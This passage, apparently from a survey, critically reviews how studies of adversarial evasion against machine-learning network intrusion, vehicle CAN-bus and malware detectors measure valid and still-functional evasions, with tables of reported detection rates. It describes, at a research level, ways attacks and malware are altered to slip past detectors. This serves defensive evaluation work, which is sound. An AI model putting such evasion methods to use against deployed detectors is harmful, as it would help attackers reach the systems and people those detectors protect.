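Sheatsley and colleagues used the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that network rules give a detector no extra protection. Their generator changes an influential feature, resolves any conflict with the rules, and then chooses the next feature. For example, if it gives a UDP flow a service that only TCP supports, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero any feature a TCP flow cannot have.

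They trained five neural networks on NSL-KDD and five on UNSW-NB15, a more recent dataset. With full access to a model, the generator succeeded on 99% to 100% of the attacks it attempted. On two image datasets, where no such rules applied, the same method succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. In one of the NSL-KDD runs, it changed about four features per sample on average.

The detectors were weak. In that run, the model had already labelled 2,532 of the test set's 6,416 attack records (39%) as benign. The generator worked only on the other 3,884, so these models' detection rates could fall much less than that of a detector that catches nearly everything.

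Obeying the rules did not keep the attacks intact either. The generator repeatedly changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of file accesses, because most training records with those values were benign. An attack on a web server does not remain the same attack if it moves to a chat service. Sheatsley and colleagues accept that an altered attack must keep its behaviour, but they consider this hard to verify, especially on old data, so they instead froze randomly chosen features and measured how often the generator still succeeded. Its success rate began to fall when it controlled about 12 of the 41 features, and with only five it still succeeded almost half the time.

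This result makes it unlikely that a developer could fix these models by removing a handful of fragile features. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the features an attack depends on are not a random selection. An average over random selections can hide a small set of features that would stop most evasions if they were frozen.

Later generators also include the rules in the search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) computes a single alteration to apply to many samples. It evaded detection more often than two earlier methods and took less computing time, which the paper attributes partly to its systematic handling of constraints. *CPAD* (Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) presents a testing tool for security analysts, meant to generate samples that stay valid and malicious but that the detector misses. The paper reports that, in tests on password guessing,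 botnet traffic and two types of denial of service, the samples evaded a deep-learning detector while retaining the characteristics of the attacks. Those characteristics are properties of the flow data, so the result is stronger evidence that the samples are consistent than that the attacks would still affect a victim.

### Discarding a sample and searching again

Grini and colleagues found that valid samples were scarce, but Sheatsley and colleagues found them almost every time. Both results can be correct because the two groups asked different questions.

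An unconstrained generator returns one altered row for each attack, and a filter records a failure if that row breaks a rule. But the generator doesn't search specifically for rows that obey the rules, so it may miss one that would also have evaded the detector. In the worked example, a filter would discard the row in which only the rate was halved. A search that recalculated the rate after every change could have found the slower flow, which obeys both identities.

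Suppose that, for E of the D attacks detected before alteration, the feasible set contains at least one evading row within the budget. Let V be the number of evading rows that survive the filter. Each surviving row proves that one exists for its attack, so

V / D ≤ E / D

Filtering therefore gives a lower bound on how often evasion is possible in feature space. This bound can be far below the true rate if the generator is not constrained by the rules. Grini and colleagues report that four of their generators produced no valid samples at all against a convolutional network, and they interpret this as robustness. But if every sample breaks a rule, the network has not been tested on valid inputs, so the result is weak evidence that it would withstand them.

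Besides discarding a sample or searching again, a tester can repair the finished sample. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, let each generator finish and then adjusted its output to satisfy a set of rules. The rules froze the protocol, service and connection state, limited the range of every feature, and preserved some of the statistical relations between features. The success rates below count both missed attacks and benign flows that caused false alarms after being altered.

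| Generator | Dataset | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | UNSW-NB15 | Almost 100% | 0.001% or less |
| DeepFool | IoT-23 (traffic from connected devices) | 95.15% | 34.36% |
| Carlini–Wagner | UNSW-NB15 | 99.30% | 42.20% |
| ZOO, a black-box method that estimates gradients from scores | UNSW-NB15 | About 20% | About 20% |

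DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so even a small correction can push the sample back. Alhussien and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the repair disrupts the straight-line approximation DeepFool uses to find the boundary. The black-box method's success rate barely fell, but it was already low, and the target in this test was a decision tree instead of a neural network. When the target was a neural network, the rules reduced the method's success more, though still much less than they did for the other two methods.

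After repair, 80.88% of the DeepFool samples and 75.85% of the Carlini–Wagner samples were valid by the researchers' own measure. The experiment did not continue searching after each repair, though doing so might have recovered some of the lost evasions.

### Zaro's test on corrected flows

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran the search both with and without such repairs at every step. The study used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset whose original version had errors in how flows were built and labelled. Removing duplicates left about 1.7 million flows, each with 82 features. The attacks came from six families: denial of service, distributed denial of service (from many machines at once), port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks.

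The generators could change 42 of the features. Zaro reasoned that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies, so the server's packets, the protocol and the TCP flags stayed fixed. Some of the 42, such as the flow's overall byte rate, still depend partly on the victim, so the imagined attacker has more freedom than a real one would.

Zaro tested two tree-based models (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). It set each model's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on benign flows. It repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the data samples and the models' starting values. The adversarial-sample generators included gradient methods, black-box searches and a search designed for tree models.

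The perturbation budget applied to a standardised logarithmic scale, where a change of size ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ). Here x is the feature's value and σ is its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. For the median feature, a budget of 0.2 allowed a factor of 1.9, and 0.5 allowed a factor of 5. Zaro considers the smaller change plausible for an attacker who adjusts packet sizes and sending speed, and treats the larger one as a stress test.

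After each alteration, the basic procedure clipped values to the range in the training data, rounded whole-number features, and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in order. Zaro then checked eight arithmetic identities, including the one that links bytes, duration and bytes per second. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. Averaged over the identities, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a given identity, depending on the generator and the budget, so the share that broke at least one may be higher. The rates were still 74% to 81% at the smallest budget, 0.05, so limiting the size of the changes did not keep the flows consistent.

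Zaro then reran the main generators, this time recalculating the dependent features after every step. The table gives each detector's lowest detection rate under any of the generators at budgets up to 0.2, and its rate under the strongest black-box search at a budget of 0.5.

| Detector | Up to 0.2, identities not enforced | Up to 0.2, enforced | At 0.5, not enforced | At 0.5, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
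| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

(The search designed for trees, which supplies the 99.7% in the column for budgets up to 0.2 without enforcement, was not part of the repeat run. Without it, both tree models scored 99.8% there too.)

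Enforcing the identities changed little. This was almost inevitable for the tree models, because the generators had hardly ever evaded them before. The convolutional network at the larger budget is a better test. It detected nearly all the attacks before alteration, but missed about 79% of them after alteration with the identities enforced. If Zaro had instead discarded the inconsistent flows and counted them as failures, the valid evasion rate could not have exceeded 26%, because at most that share of the altered flows would have remained. With the same detector and the same eight identities, only the search that enforced the identities showed that many consistent flows could evade detection.

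The transformer detected slightly fewer attacks when the identities were enforced. A complete search can't find more evasions under extra rules, so the drop probably came from chance in an incomplete search, or from recalculated features that moved further than the budget allowed.

For the tree models, Zaro also ran an exact search, which either finds an evading row or proves that none exists within the limits. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that no evading row existed for at least 99.8% of the flows tested against the random forest and practically all of those tested against XGBoost. At 0.5, the shares were still at least 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. The search did not enforce the eight identities, but enforcing them could only have removed candidates. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely on the server's replies and the TCP flags, which the generators could not change.

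The proof covers only alterations within the budget. A small change to an attack command, like the one Verkerken and colleagues made, could move a flow outside the limits of Zaro's search.

### Why the evasion rates still disagree

Sheatsley and colleagues evaded their models almost every time, while Zaro's generators evaded the convolutional network about 9% of the time at budgets up to 0.2 and the tree models less than 1% of the time. Constraint handling does not explain this difference, since both searched within rules, but their rules allowed very different changes. Sheatsley and colleagues limited how many features the generator could change, and let it switch the service and even the protocol. Zaro prohibited switching either one and limited how much each of the 42 permitted features could change.

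The size of the budget alone can account for much of the difference. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 cut detection by Zaro's convolutional network from 90.9% to 18.7%, on the same data and with the same features available. Whether this model is robust or fragile therefore depends on whether an attacker could realistically change a typical feature by a factor of two or a factor of five. Flow records alone are not enough to determine this, and the answer probably differs between a password-guessing tool and a flood.

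Results also depend on how the test data is chosen. Zaro's main experiment assigned flows to training and testing at random, so nearly identical flows from one attack session could appear in both sets. This makes the test attacks unusually similar to the training data. Zaro then retrained three of the models on the earliest 70% of flows in each family and tested them on the rest. The convolutional network's worst-case detection fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while both tree models stayed above 98%.

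### Altered attacks and unseen attacks

Some researchers use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for zero-day attacks, which a detector has never encountered. Zaro planned to do the same, and added held-out attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like unseen ones. They did not, and the paper became a study of that difference.

In the held-out test, Zaro retrained each detector on benign traffic and five of the six attack families, then reset its threshold for 1% false positives. The table shows the share of the held-out family that each detector caught, averaged over the five seeds.

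| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
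| Mean of the six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The same four types of model detected between 90.9% and 99.7% of altered attacks in the worst case. The gap between detection of altered attacks and detection of new attack types ranges from 24 percentage points for the random forest to 72 for the transformer. An altered flow stays close to an attack in the detector's training data, whereas a new type of attack may look entirely different. Distributed denial of service was the only family that every model still detected, probably because it resembles the ordinary denial of service that remained in the training data.

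The results behind the averages varied widely between seeds. The transformer caught 88.2% of the unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of the unseen port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. Whether a detector catches a new attack can thus depend on which flows were in its training sample. The botnet and web-attack results are especially uncertain, with only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, but the gaps are still 24 to 66 points without those two families.

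The two measures also weight attack families differently, since the largest families dominate the figure for altered attacks while the held-out mean counts every family equally. When Zaro averaged both by family, the gaps were 23 to 66 points. When Zaro tested on later traffic, the gaps were still 29 points for the random forest and more than 60 for XGBoost and the convolutional network.

Training for unfamiliar inputs did not solve the problem. Zaro retrained the tree models to recognise each known family separately and to flag any flow they could not confidently call benign. This raised XGBoost's mean detection of held-out families to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%. Two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6% of the unseen attacks. Many benign flows are odd, and with false alarms limited to 1%, an attack has to look stranger than almost all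 of them to be caught. Zaro did not try more advanced methods for unknown inputs.

Scores on altered attacks may still help a developer choose between broad types of model, since the tree models did better than the neural networks on both altered and unseen attacks. The scores did not help distinguish between the tree models, because the random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to alteration but the random forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks. With only four models, the correlation between the two rankings (0.60) could easily be due to chance.

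The area under the ROC curve, another common measure, can mislead in the same way. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow. For unseen port scans, XGBoost had an area of 0.949, where 1 is perfect, yet it caught only about 10% of them at the 1% threshold. Most scans scored higher than most benign flows, but not high enough to trigger an alarm.

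Zaro repeated the experiment on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three of the models and three seeds. The gaps were 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network. This time the tree models caught almost all the flows from most unseen families, but port scans were still hard to detect. The random forest caught 44.5% of them, XGBoost 17.9% and the convolutional network 11.2%.

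## Experiments that rebuild real network traffic

A generator can edit flow records without sending any traffic. In a traffic-level test, the tester turns the altered flow into packets, sends or replays them, captures what arrives, and recomputes the features before running the detector. This shows whether the alteration survives the steps that ordinary traffic goes through.

The experiments in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* replayed unaltered attacks from CIC-DDoS2019, a recording of more than 150 GB of traffic in 1,000 packet files. A separate program sent the packets to the detector's machine over a real network interface, keeping the original time gaps between them. Software on the detector's side then converted the packets into flow features. An evasion test adds one step at the start, where a generator alters the traffic.

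Many researchers stop before sending the altered traffic over a network. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) lists packet timing and traffic shaping (control of the sending rate) among the obstacles to sending it. The paper states that existing replay tools should reproduce the traffic faithfully, but leaves the experiments to future work.

### What changes on the way to the detector

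Timing is the easiest property to lose when features are turned back into traffic. A row of features can specify a gap of any length between packets, but a packet file stores times only to a fixed precision. The sending computer may also release a packet slightly late, and every device along the route can add delay. A sample that evades the detector only because of very precise gaps may therefore be detected after it crosses the network.

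The other machine's replies are harder to rebuild because the attacker does not control them. A replay usually takes them from the recording. Suppose a request left at 0 milliseconds and the reply came at 30. If the generator delays the request to 50 milliseconds, the recorded reply arrives 20 milliseconds before the request. The tester can move the reply to 80 milliseconds, but that assumes the server would still take 30 milliseconds to respond. A live server might answer more slowly or close the connection.

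The receiver might also refuse the replayed packets. *ICSSIM* (2022), a paper on a framework for simulating industrial control networks, notes that each TCP connection relies on random sequence numbers and that a receiver rejects packets with duplicate ones. A detector that only monitors traffic can still analyze the replayed packets, so a tester can measure an evasion rate on traffic that no server would have accepted.

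Features calculated from captured packets automatically satisfy the arithmetic constraints, which removes one source of impossible samples. However, they may differ from the feature values the generator produced. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. If the generator's output includes both changes, the rebuilt flow must omit one of them, and the detector's score may rise again. Editing packet headers carries a further risk, because the destination discards packets whose headers are wrong.

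### An alteration that a packet file erased

Timing can be lost before a packet leaves the computer. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested an existing generator called PANDA on traffic from phones, televisions, cameras and other connected devices. PANDA represents 235 consecutive packets as a square image. Each row encodes one packet's addresses, ports, length and the gap since the previous packet in 235 bits. The image can be converted back into packets, which seems to solve the problem that most feature mappings cannot be reversed.

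The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns only from benign traffic, so it should reconstruct attacks badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. To evade the detector, the generator changes only the 32 bits in each row that encode the gap.

| Version of the altered attack | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Kept in memory as an image | Clearly different from the original attack's |
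| Saved as a packet file and read back | Close to the original attack's |

Bunzel and Siwakoti give two reasons for the reversal. Saving the traffic partly undoes the generator's changes, because the file stores gaps in whole microseconds and its timestamps have to move forward. The other likely reason is that a position in the image can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a bit in a real timing field has to be either 0 or 1.

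The paper plots this result as errors but gives no evasion rate for either version, so the number of samples that became detectable again is unknown. The plot is still a reason to doubt evasion rates measured on such images without rebuilding the packets.

It also affects the paper's main results, which concern two additional detectors designed to recognise PANDA's alterations. One checks whether the reconstruction error is concentrated in the timing bits. It flagged 38,947 of 39,058 altered samples (99.7%), but all of these samples were images in memory. The other examines only the timing bits and flagged 1,323 of 1,342 samples (98.6%) that had gone through a packet file. The two rates are not comparable, and neither was measured on traffic that was both real and still evasive. The second detector may have learned to recognise marks left by the conversion. Passing unaltered attacks through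 the same conversion would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

Bunzel and Siwakoti conclude that attacks of this type are feasible against realistic traffic, but their own comparison suggests otherwise for this generator. They concede that the loss limits its practical threat, though they expect that later generators could produce timing changes that survive being saved.

### Scoring a replay

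The measurement method in *NetGuise*, the study of censorship classifiers, would also suit intrusion detectors. Under this method, a flow is valid only if the generator keeps the packets' number, order and direction and adds only padding or delay. The flow must also stay within limits on packet size, extra bandwidth and extra delay, and contain no inconsistencies in the transport protocol.

The researchers count every invalid flow as a failed evasion, but their score isn't quite the valid evasion rate because the denominator includes every test flow, even any that the classifier would have mislabelled without alteration. They therefore also replay the original flows through the same test network. If the classifier mislabels an original flow, that error can't be attributed to the generator.

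For a sample of 200 altered flows, they calculate the score once directly and once after replaying the flows through an emulated network, capturing traffic where a censor would sit. The difference between the two scores shows how much the replay reduces evasion. They attribute the loss to scheduling delays that varied by about 2 milliseconds, which is 2,000 times the microsecond precision that had already made PANDA fail. Another test replays many altered flows at once and counts dropped packets, because padding that is harmless in one flow can overload a shared link.

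An intrusion test could not use the validity rules from *NetGuise* unchanged. *NetGuise* assumes cooperating machines at both ends of the connection, so the generator can shape traffic in both directions. A victim's server would not cooperate, so the rules would have to forbid changes to its replies.

### Well-formed packets and working attacks

*NetGuise* also inspects the rebuilt packets with Wireshark, a standard traffic analyser, looking for a correct opening handshake, consistent sequence numbers and an intact encrypted session. It then checks that the replay tool sent every packet. Passing these checks is good evidence that the packets are well formed, but it does not show that a server acted on them. The packet count comes from the sending machine, so it does not show that the packets arrived either.

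Someone evading a censor mainly needs to deliver the original content, but an attacker usually needs to have a particular effect on the victim. A flood has to slow the server down, a password-guessing tool has to learn whether each guess was right, and a scan has to find the open ports. To show that an altered attack still works, a tester has to run the original and altered versions against a live target and measure the effect of each.

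elShehaby and Matrawy say that existing packet-level attacks on network detectors lack this kind of evaluation. Yet their own table of the three most practical attacks credits all of them with preserving the malicious function. For one, the stated reason is that the content of the attack packets stayed the same. That is fairly strong evidence for an attack that consists of a malicious database command, but much weaker for a flood, which also depends on speed.

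### Evasion inside a car

An attack on a car matters for its physical effect. Control units for the engine, brakes and other parts exchange short messages over a shared line, the CAN bus, which has no encryption or authentication. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls one unit on this line. Extra messages would change the normal timing of the traffic, which is easy to detect, so a careful attacker silences another unit and sends false messages in its place at the usual rate.

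Each message contains several signals, such as a sensor reading or a command. Manufacturers rarely publish what the bits mean, so the researchers inferred the signals from how often each bit changes. The generator may alter only the attacker's messages, and it rounds every altered signal to a value the available bits can hold. These rules keep the messages well formed, but they don't guarantee that a value makes physical sense.

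The researchers tested six detectors on seven attacks. Five were synthetic and added to a recording of more than two hours of driving, and two came from recordings of live attacks on a vehicle. CANdito and the simple network are autoencoders. The other four detectors predict the next message and raise an alarm if the real one differs too much from the prediction.

| Detector | Detected before alteration | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
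|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| CANdito | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Short LSTM | 71% | 47% | 64% | 64% |
| Long LSTM | 69% | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| Short GRU | 71% | 49% | 64% | 64% |
| Long GRU | 71% | 48% | 64% | 64% |

(LSTM and GRU are types of neural network for sequences. The first column of figures averages the published rates for the seven attacks, and the others also average over the generators.)

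The grey-box attacker, who had the detector's training data but not its model, did almost no better than the black-box attacker, who had neither. But the black-box attacker trained a substitute detector on a separate part of the same dataset. A real attacker would probably have to record traffic from a different car of the same model, which could make the substitute less accurate.

Some individual results were far more extreme than the averages. All six detectors caught every message in the live gear-spoofing attack before alteration. One generator, using the simple network as its substitute and the same training data as the detectors, cut detection to between 14% and 17% for all six. With separate training data, the same combination had no effect.

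Longari and colleagues then plotted some of the altered signals to see whether the attacks kept their purpose. A few did, but in others the generator had moved the false signal so close to the normal one that the result was almost the same as no attack. Such messages count as misses in the table's detection rates, although an alarm would have served little purpose. The paper shows examples but doesn't count them, so the evasion rate for attacks that still work is unknown.

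Speed is another limit, because the search queries a model repeatedly while traffic on the bus continues. The researchers therefore tested whether sequences prepared in advance would still evade detection at other points in the recording. For two of the twelve message types, whose signals changed slowly, they found many suitable points. For the other ten, they found few, and success generally required the preceding traffic to be almost identical to the original. They had no test vehicle, so they could not observe how a car or its other control units would respond to the altered messages.

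### A realistic attacker with untested samples

Power grids also tie a detector's inputs to physical equipment. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek assume the attacker is an insider with administrative access to the grid's network. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can record traffic to train substitute models, but doesn't know the detector's algorithm. The data came from a laboratory grid with two generators and four relays that open circuit breakers. Of the 128 features, 116 are measurements such as voltage, current and frequency, and the rest come from logs.

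The researchers altered the recorded rows with two methods. One moves all the features in a single gradient step, and the other changes a few influential features. The table gives the share of all test records that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Single step, smallest budget | Single step, largest budget | Few influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
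| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

These accuracy figures include benign records, so they are not detection rates. The paper also reports recall, but on unaltered data it equals accuracy to four decimal places for every classifier, as happens when recall is averaged over both classes in proportion to their size. It therefore does not isolate missed attacks either. If half the test records were attacks and the results for benign records stayed the same, XGBoost's 22.6-point drop in accuracy would mean a drop of about 45 points in its detection rate. Naive Bayes was a poor detector from the start, since guessing would be right about half the time on evenly divided data.

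Mutua and colleagues give a plausible account of the attacker's access, but that does not make their samples realistic. They say that their method obeys the constraints of the domain, but they describe no check on the altered rows and report no packets sent or replayed. The features include impedance, which depends on voltage and current much as a flow's byte rate depends on bytes and duration. A generator that changes all three electrical values independently will usually produce measurements that no power line could. The threat model also describes a detector that reads network flows, whereas most of the features it was tested on are electrical measurements.

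### Detectors that retrain every day

In all these tests, the detector stays the same while the generator works. elShehaby and Matrawy tested what happens if it changes. They built three detectors on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flow data and retrained them daily on a random sample from all the days so far, with no adversarial examples included. Three gradient-based generators had full access to each model on the first day. The researchers then used the same gradients against the retrained models one and two days later, because they assumed an attacker needs time to prepare.

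The results for one many-step generator show how quickly the old gradients lost their effect. The figures are the shares of attacks detected.

| Detector | Before alteration | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

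The evasion rate against the neural network fell from about 50% to 10% after one day, then rose to 14%. The rate against the support vector machine fell from 100% to zero. The convolutional network missed few attacks even on the first day, but its overall accuracy dropped to 58.4%. Most of its errors were false alarms, because the researchers had altered the benign flows too.

Retraining may not explain the whole recovery. The paper reports no results for an unretrained detector on the same later days, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the data. The experiment also altered feature values rather than packets, so it provides little evidence about whether the first day's evasions could have existed as traffic.

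elShehaby and Matrawy argue that they gave the attacker the greatest possible access and the defender only the simplest form of retraining, which should make the result conservative. But an attacker with full access could read the new model each morning and calculate new gradients. They did not test a generator that did this, or one that kept a substitute model up to date with fresh traffic. They also expect that random alterations, which use no knowledge of the model, would lose little from retraining, but they did not test that either. The measured drop therefore applies to attackers who fall behind.

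*NetGuise* lets both the generator and the classifier adapt. Each round trains a new generator, measures its success against the current classifier, and then trains a new classifier on the original data plus altered flows with their correct labels. An intrusion test could use the same design, but with fresh test traffic in every round. In *NetGuise*, the altered flows used to train the classifier are versions of the test flows, so the classifier is tested on the same underlying connections in the next round. Fresh traffic would show whether it had learned to recognise the generator's alterations or only those particular flows.

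## Checking that altered malware still works

A tester who alters a program file can run the result and observe what it does. This makes it possible to test for preserved semantics, the formal condition that an altered sample must still do what the original did. Researchers can report the outcome as a functional rate:

Functional rate = altered programs that pass a stated test / altered programs tested

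The test may be anything from a check of the file's structure to a comparison of the program's recorded behaviour over several runs.

Many studies don't report what share of their altered programs still work. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eleven earlier papers on evasive malware. In three, the researchers ran altered programs in a sandbox, and in one they checked the programs by hand. The other seven included no empirical check, though one of them altered only feature values and so had no program to run.

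### What each test establishes

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) divides tests of altered Android malware into two groups. Smoke tests check that a tool can rebuild the altered app and that a device will install it. Runtime tests start the app and check for crashes, error messages or changes in behaviour. Together with structural checks, these tests can be ranked from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

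| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intact file structure | The file obeys the rules of its format | Whether the operating system will accept it |
| Installation | The operating system accepts it | Whether the program can run |
| Launch without a crash | The program starts and keeps running for a while | Whether it does anything harmful |
| Clean execution logs | The system recorded no fatal error | Whether every malicious part still acts |
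| Matching behaviour traces | The program repeated the operations recorded from the original | Operations that neither run reached, and the effect on a victim |

A behaviour trace records a program's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or contact a server. Traces matter for malware because, as Scano and colleagues point out, the harmful part often runs in the background, shows nothing on the screen and may write nothing to the log. An altered app could open normally, display all its menus and log no errors, yet no longer steal any data.

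Some papers describe structural checks as tests of functionality. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) tested a defence against samples they describe as preserving functionality. They report four checks: the overall file structure, the file's sections, its table of imported functions, and whether the randomness of its bytes stays within set bounds. Between 87.3% and 96.1% of samples passed each check. But the paper doesn't report running any altered program, so the first three checks show only that most files were well formed. The randomness check doesn't show even this, because a file can have unusually random bytes and still run.

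The table also gives a "combined" pass rate of 92.4%, which is the average of the rates for the four checks. The share of samples that passed all four could be anywhere from 69.4% to 87.3%, the pass rate for the hardest check, depending on how far the failures overlapped. The "overall success" rate of 24.9% is consistent with multiplying the evasion rate by the pass rate twice, which would count the structural failures twice. Multiplying once would give about 27%, but that figure would still include any well-formed program that crashes when it starts.

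### Malware that hides and code that never runs

Testers need to run malware without letting it do damage, so they use a sandbox. The sandbox usually runs the malware on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a clean state after each run. Monitoring software records the malware's requests, the processes it starts and other changes it makes.

Some malware quits if it detects signs of a sandbox, so a broken sample can pass the test. If the original program and the altered version both quit after a few harmless operations, their traces match even though the malicious code never ran in either.

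In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues removed programs that matched known patterns of sandbox detection or made 15 or fewer recorded requests. They also balanced the numbers of benign and malicious files, which left about 400,000 of the original 500,000. They argue that their method would also work on malware that hides its behavior if the hiding were defeated first, but they did not test this. Their functional rate therefore applies only to malware that behaves openly in a sandbox.

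Kozák and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their alterations on benign programs, which are less likely to hide their behavior. Scano and colleagues used a real phone because some malware detects simulated phones and some apps would not install on a simulator. Their monitoring tools needed full administrative access to the phone, and some apps check for that too. They say a tester can get around such checks.

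Even malware that doesn't hide may contain code that the test never reaches because it waits for a certain date, a command from a server or a particular action by the user. Rosenberg and colleagues ran each program for two minutes and acknowledge that this can miss malware that starts its harmful activity later. *Tarallo* allowed five minutes, and Scano and colleagues allowed four. A short run also makes the test easier to pass, because the original and altered versions execute less code and so have fewer chances to differ.

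For phone apps, the results of this check depend heavily on how the tester operates the screen. Many earlier studies used a tool that taps at random, which can miss large parts of an app and takes a different path each time. Scano and colleagues used one that works through the buttons and menus systematically, so the original and altered apps receive similar input. They recorded only functions relevant to security, such as storage, networking and communication between apps. This excludes many irrelevant differences, but it would also miss damage to any part of the malware that doesn't use those functions.

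### One run or several

Rosenberg and colleagues ran each program before and after alteration and compared the two sequences of requests. An altered program passed if it made the same requests in the same order with the same results, apart from the generator's own additions. All 18,000 altered programs passed. The researchers also examined an altered version of the WannaCry ransomware by hand and found that it still encrypted files. This check is stronger evidence than any comparison of requests because it shows the harm directly, but it covers only one program.

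A perfect score is surprising under such a strict rule, because malware's behavior varies so much between runs. *Tarallo* lists causes including network conditions, the order in which the operating system schedules tasks, interference from other programs, periods of inactivity, and randomness in the malware itself. Some unaltered programs should therefore fail a test that requires the same requests in the same order. The 2017 paper does not explain how its comparison allowed for this variation.

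*Tarallo* tried to solve this problem with its five repeated runs. The researchers kept only the requests that appeared in all five runs of the original program, then pooled the requests from all five runs of the altered version. The altered program passed if the pool contained every request kept from the original. An invented example with three runs shows how the rule works, with letters standing for requests.

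| Run | Original program | Altered program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, C, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, E | A, B |
| Used in the comparison | A, B, C (in every run) | A, B, C, F (in at least one run) |

The altered program passes the rule. The rule sensibly leaves out requests D and E, which the original made in only some runs. But the altered program never made A, B and C in the same run, so an attack that needs all three would have failed every time. The rule also doesn't check the order of the requests.

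Because chance may explain some of the failures, *Tarallo* calls its functional rate of 89% a lower bound. But the example shows that a broken program could pass, so the true rate could be below 89%. As a control, the researchers could have run each unaltered program ten times and compared the first five runs with the last five under the same rule, but the paper reports no such test.

An altered program may also evade a behavioural detector in one run and not in the next, because its behaviour varies between runs. *Tarallo* gives a success rate of up to 99% for malware that the researchers altered and ran again, but that figure comes from a restricted group of 73 runs, of which 72 evaded detection. With the loosest limits on the alterations, 806 of 1,414 runs (57%) evaded detection under one search strategy and 1,018 of 1,571 (65%) under another. When the researchers edited the recorded sequences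 without running anything, up to 99% evaded the same detector.

### Testing each alteration separately

Kozák and colleagues built the generator whose transfer results Košťál and Jureček cite. They tested each type of alteration on its own before the generator used it, rather than testing the finished malware. This saves the time of generating samples that the researchers would later throw away, and it makes the cause of any failure easier to find.

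The researchers applied each alteration to 100 benign Windows programs and ran every program three times before and three times after. They compared three kinds of evidence: the requests, the processes the program started, and matches with a list of known behaviour patterns. Two reports agreed on a kind of evidence if that evidence was at least 95% the same. They chose this threshold so that unaltered programs would reliably match themselves, which is the sort of control that *Tarallo* lacks. According to the text, a program passed if at least two of the three kinds of evidence matched.

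The published procedure is more lenient than the one described in the text. It adds the matches from all three runs of the altered program and requires only two in total. A program that started the right processes in two runs would pass even if its requests never matched. If the researchers used this version, some of the passes are weaker evidence that the malware still works than they appear.

Kozák and colleagues still found large differences when they tested the alterations from four frameworks, including their own. One common type of alteration left 98 of the 100 programs working when their framework applied it, but only 4 when an older framework did. An alteration that sounds harmless may therefore break most programs if the software applies it badly. Six of the ten alterations in their own framework left all 100 programs working, while the worst left 66 working.

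These figures do not give a functional rate for the finished malware, because the generator could make up to 50 alterations to a single file. If each alteration left a program working 98% of the time and failures were independent, 82% of programs would still work after ten alterations and 36% after 50. Real failures are probably not independent, since a program that survives an alteration once may well survive it again. But malware may also be more fragile than the benign programs in the test, for example if it checks its own file for changes. The tests on benign programs are therefore not enough to convert the generator's evasion rate of 53.84% against its target classifier into a valid evasion rate.

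### Programs that failed before alteration

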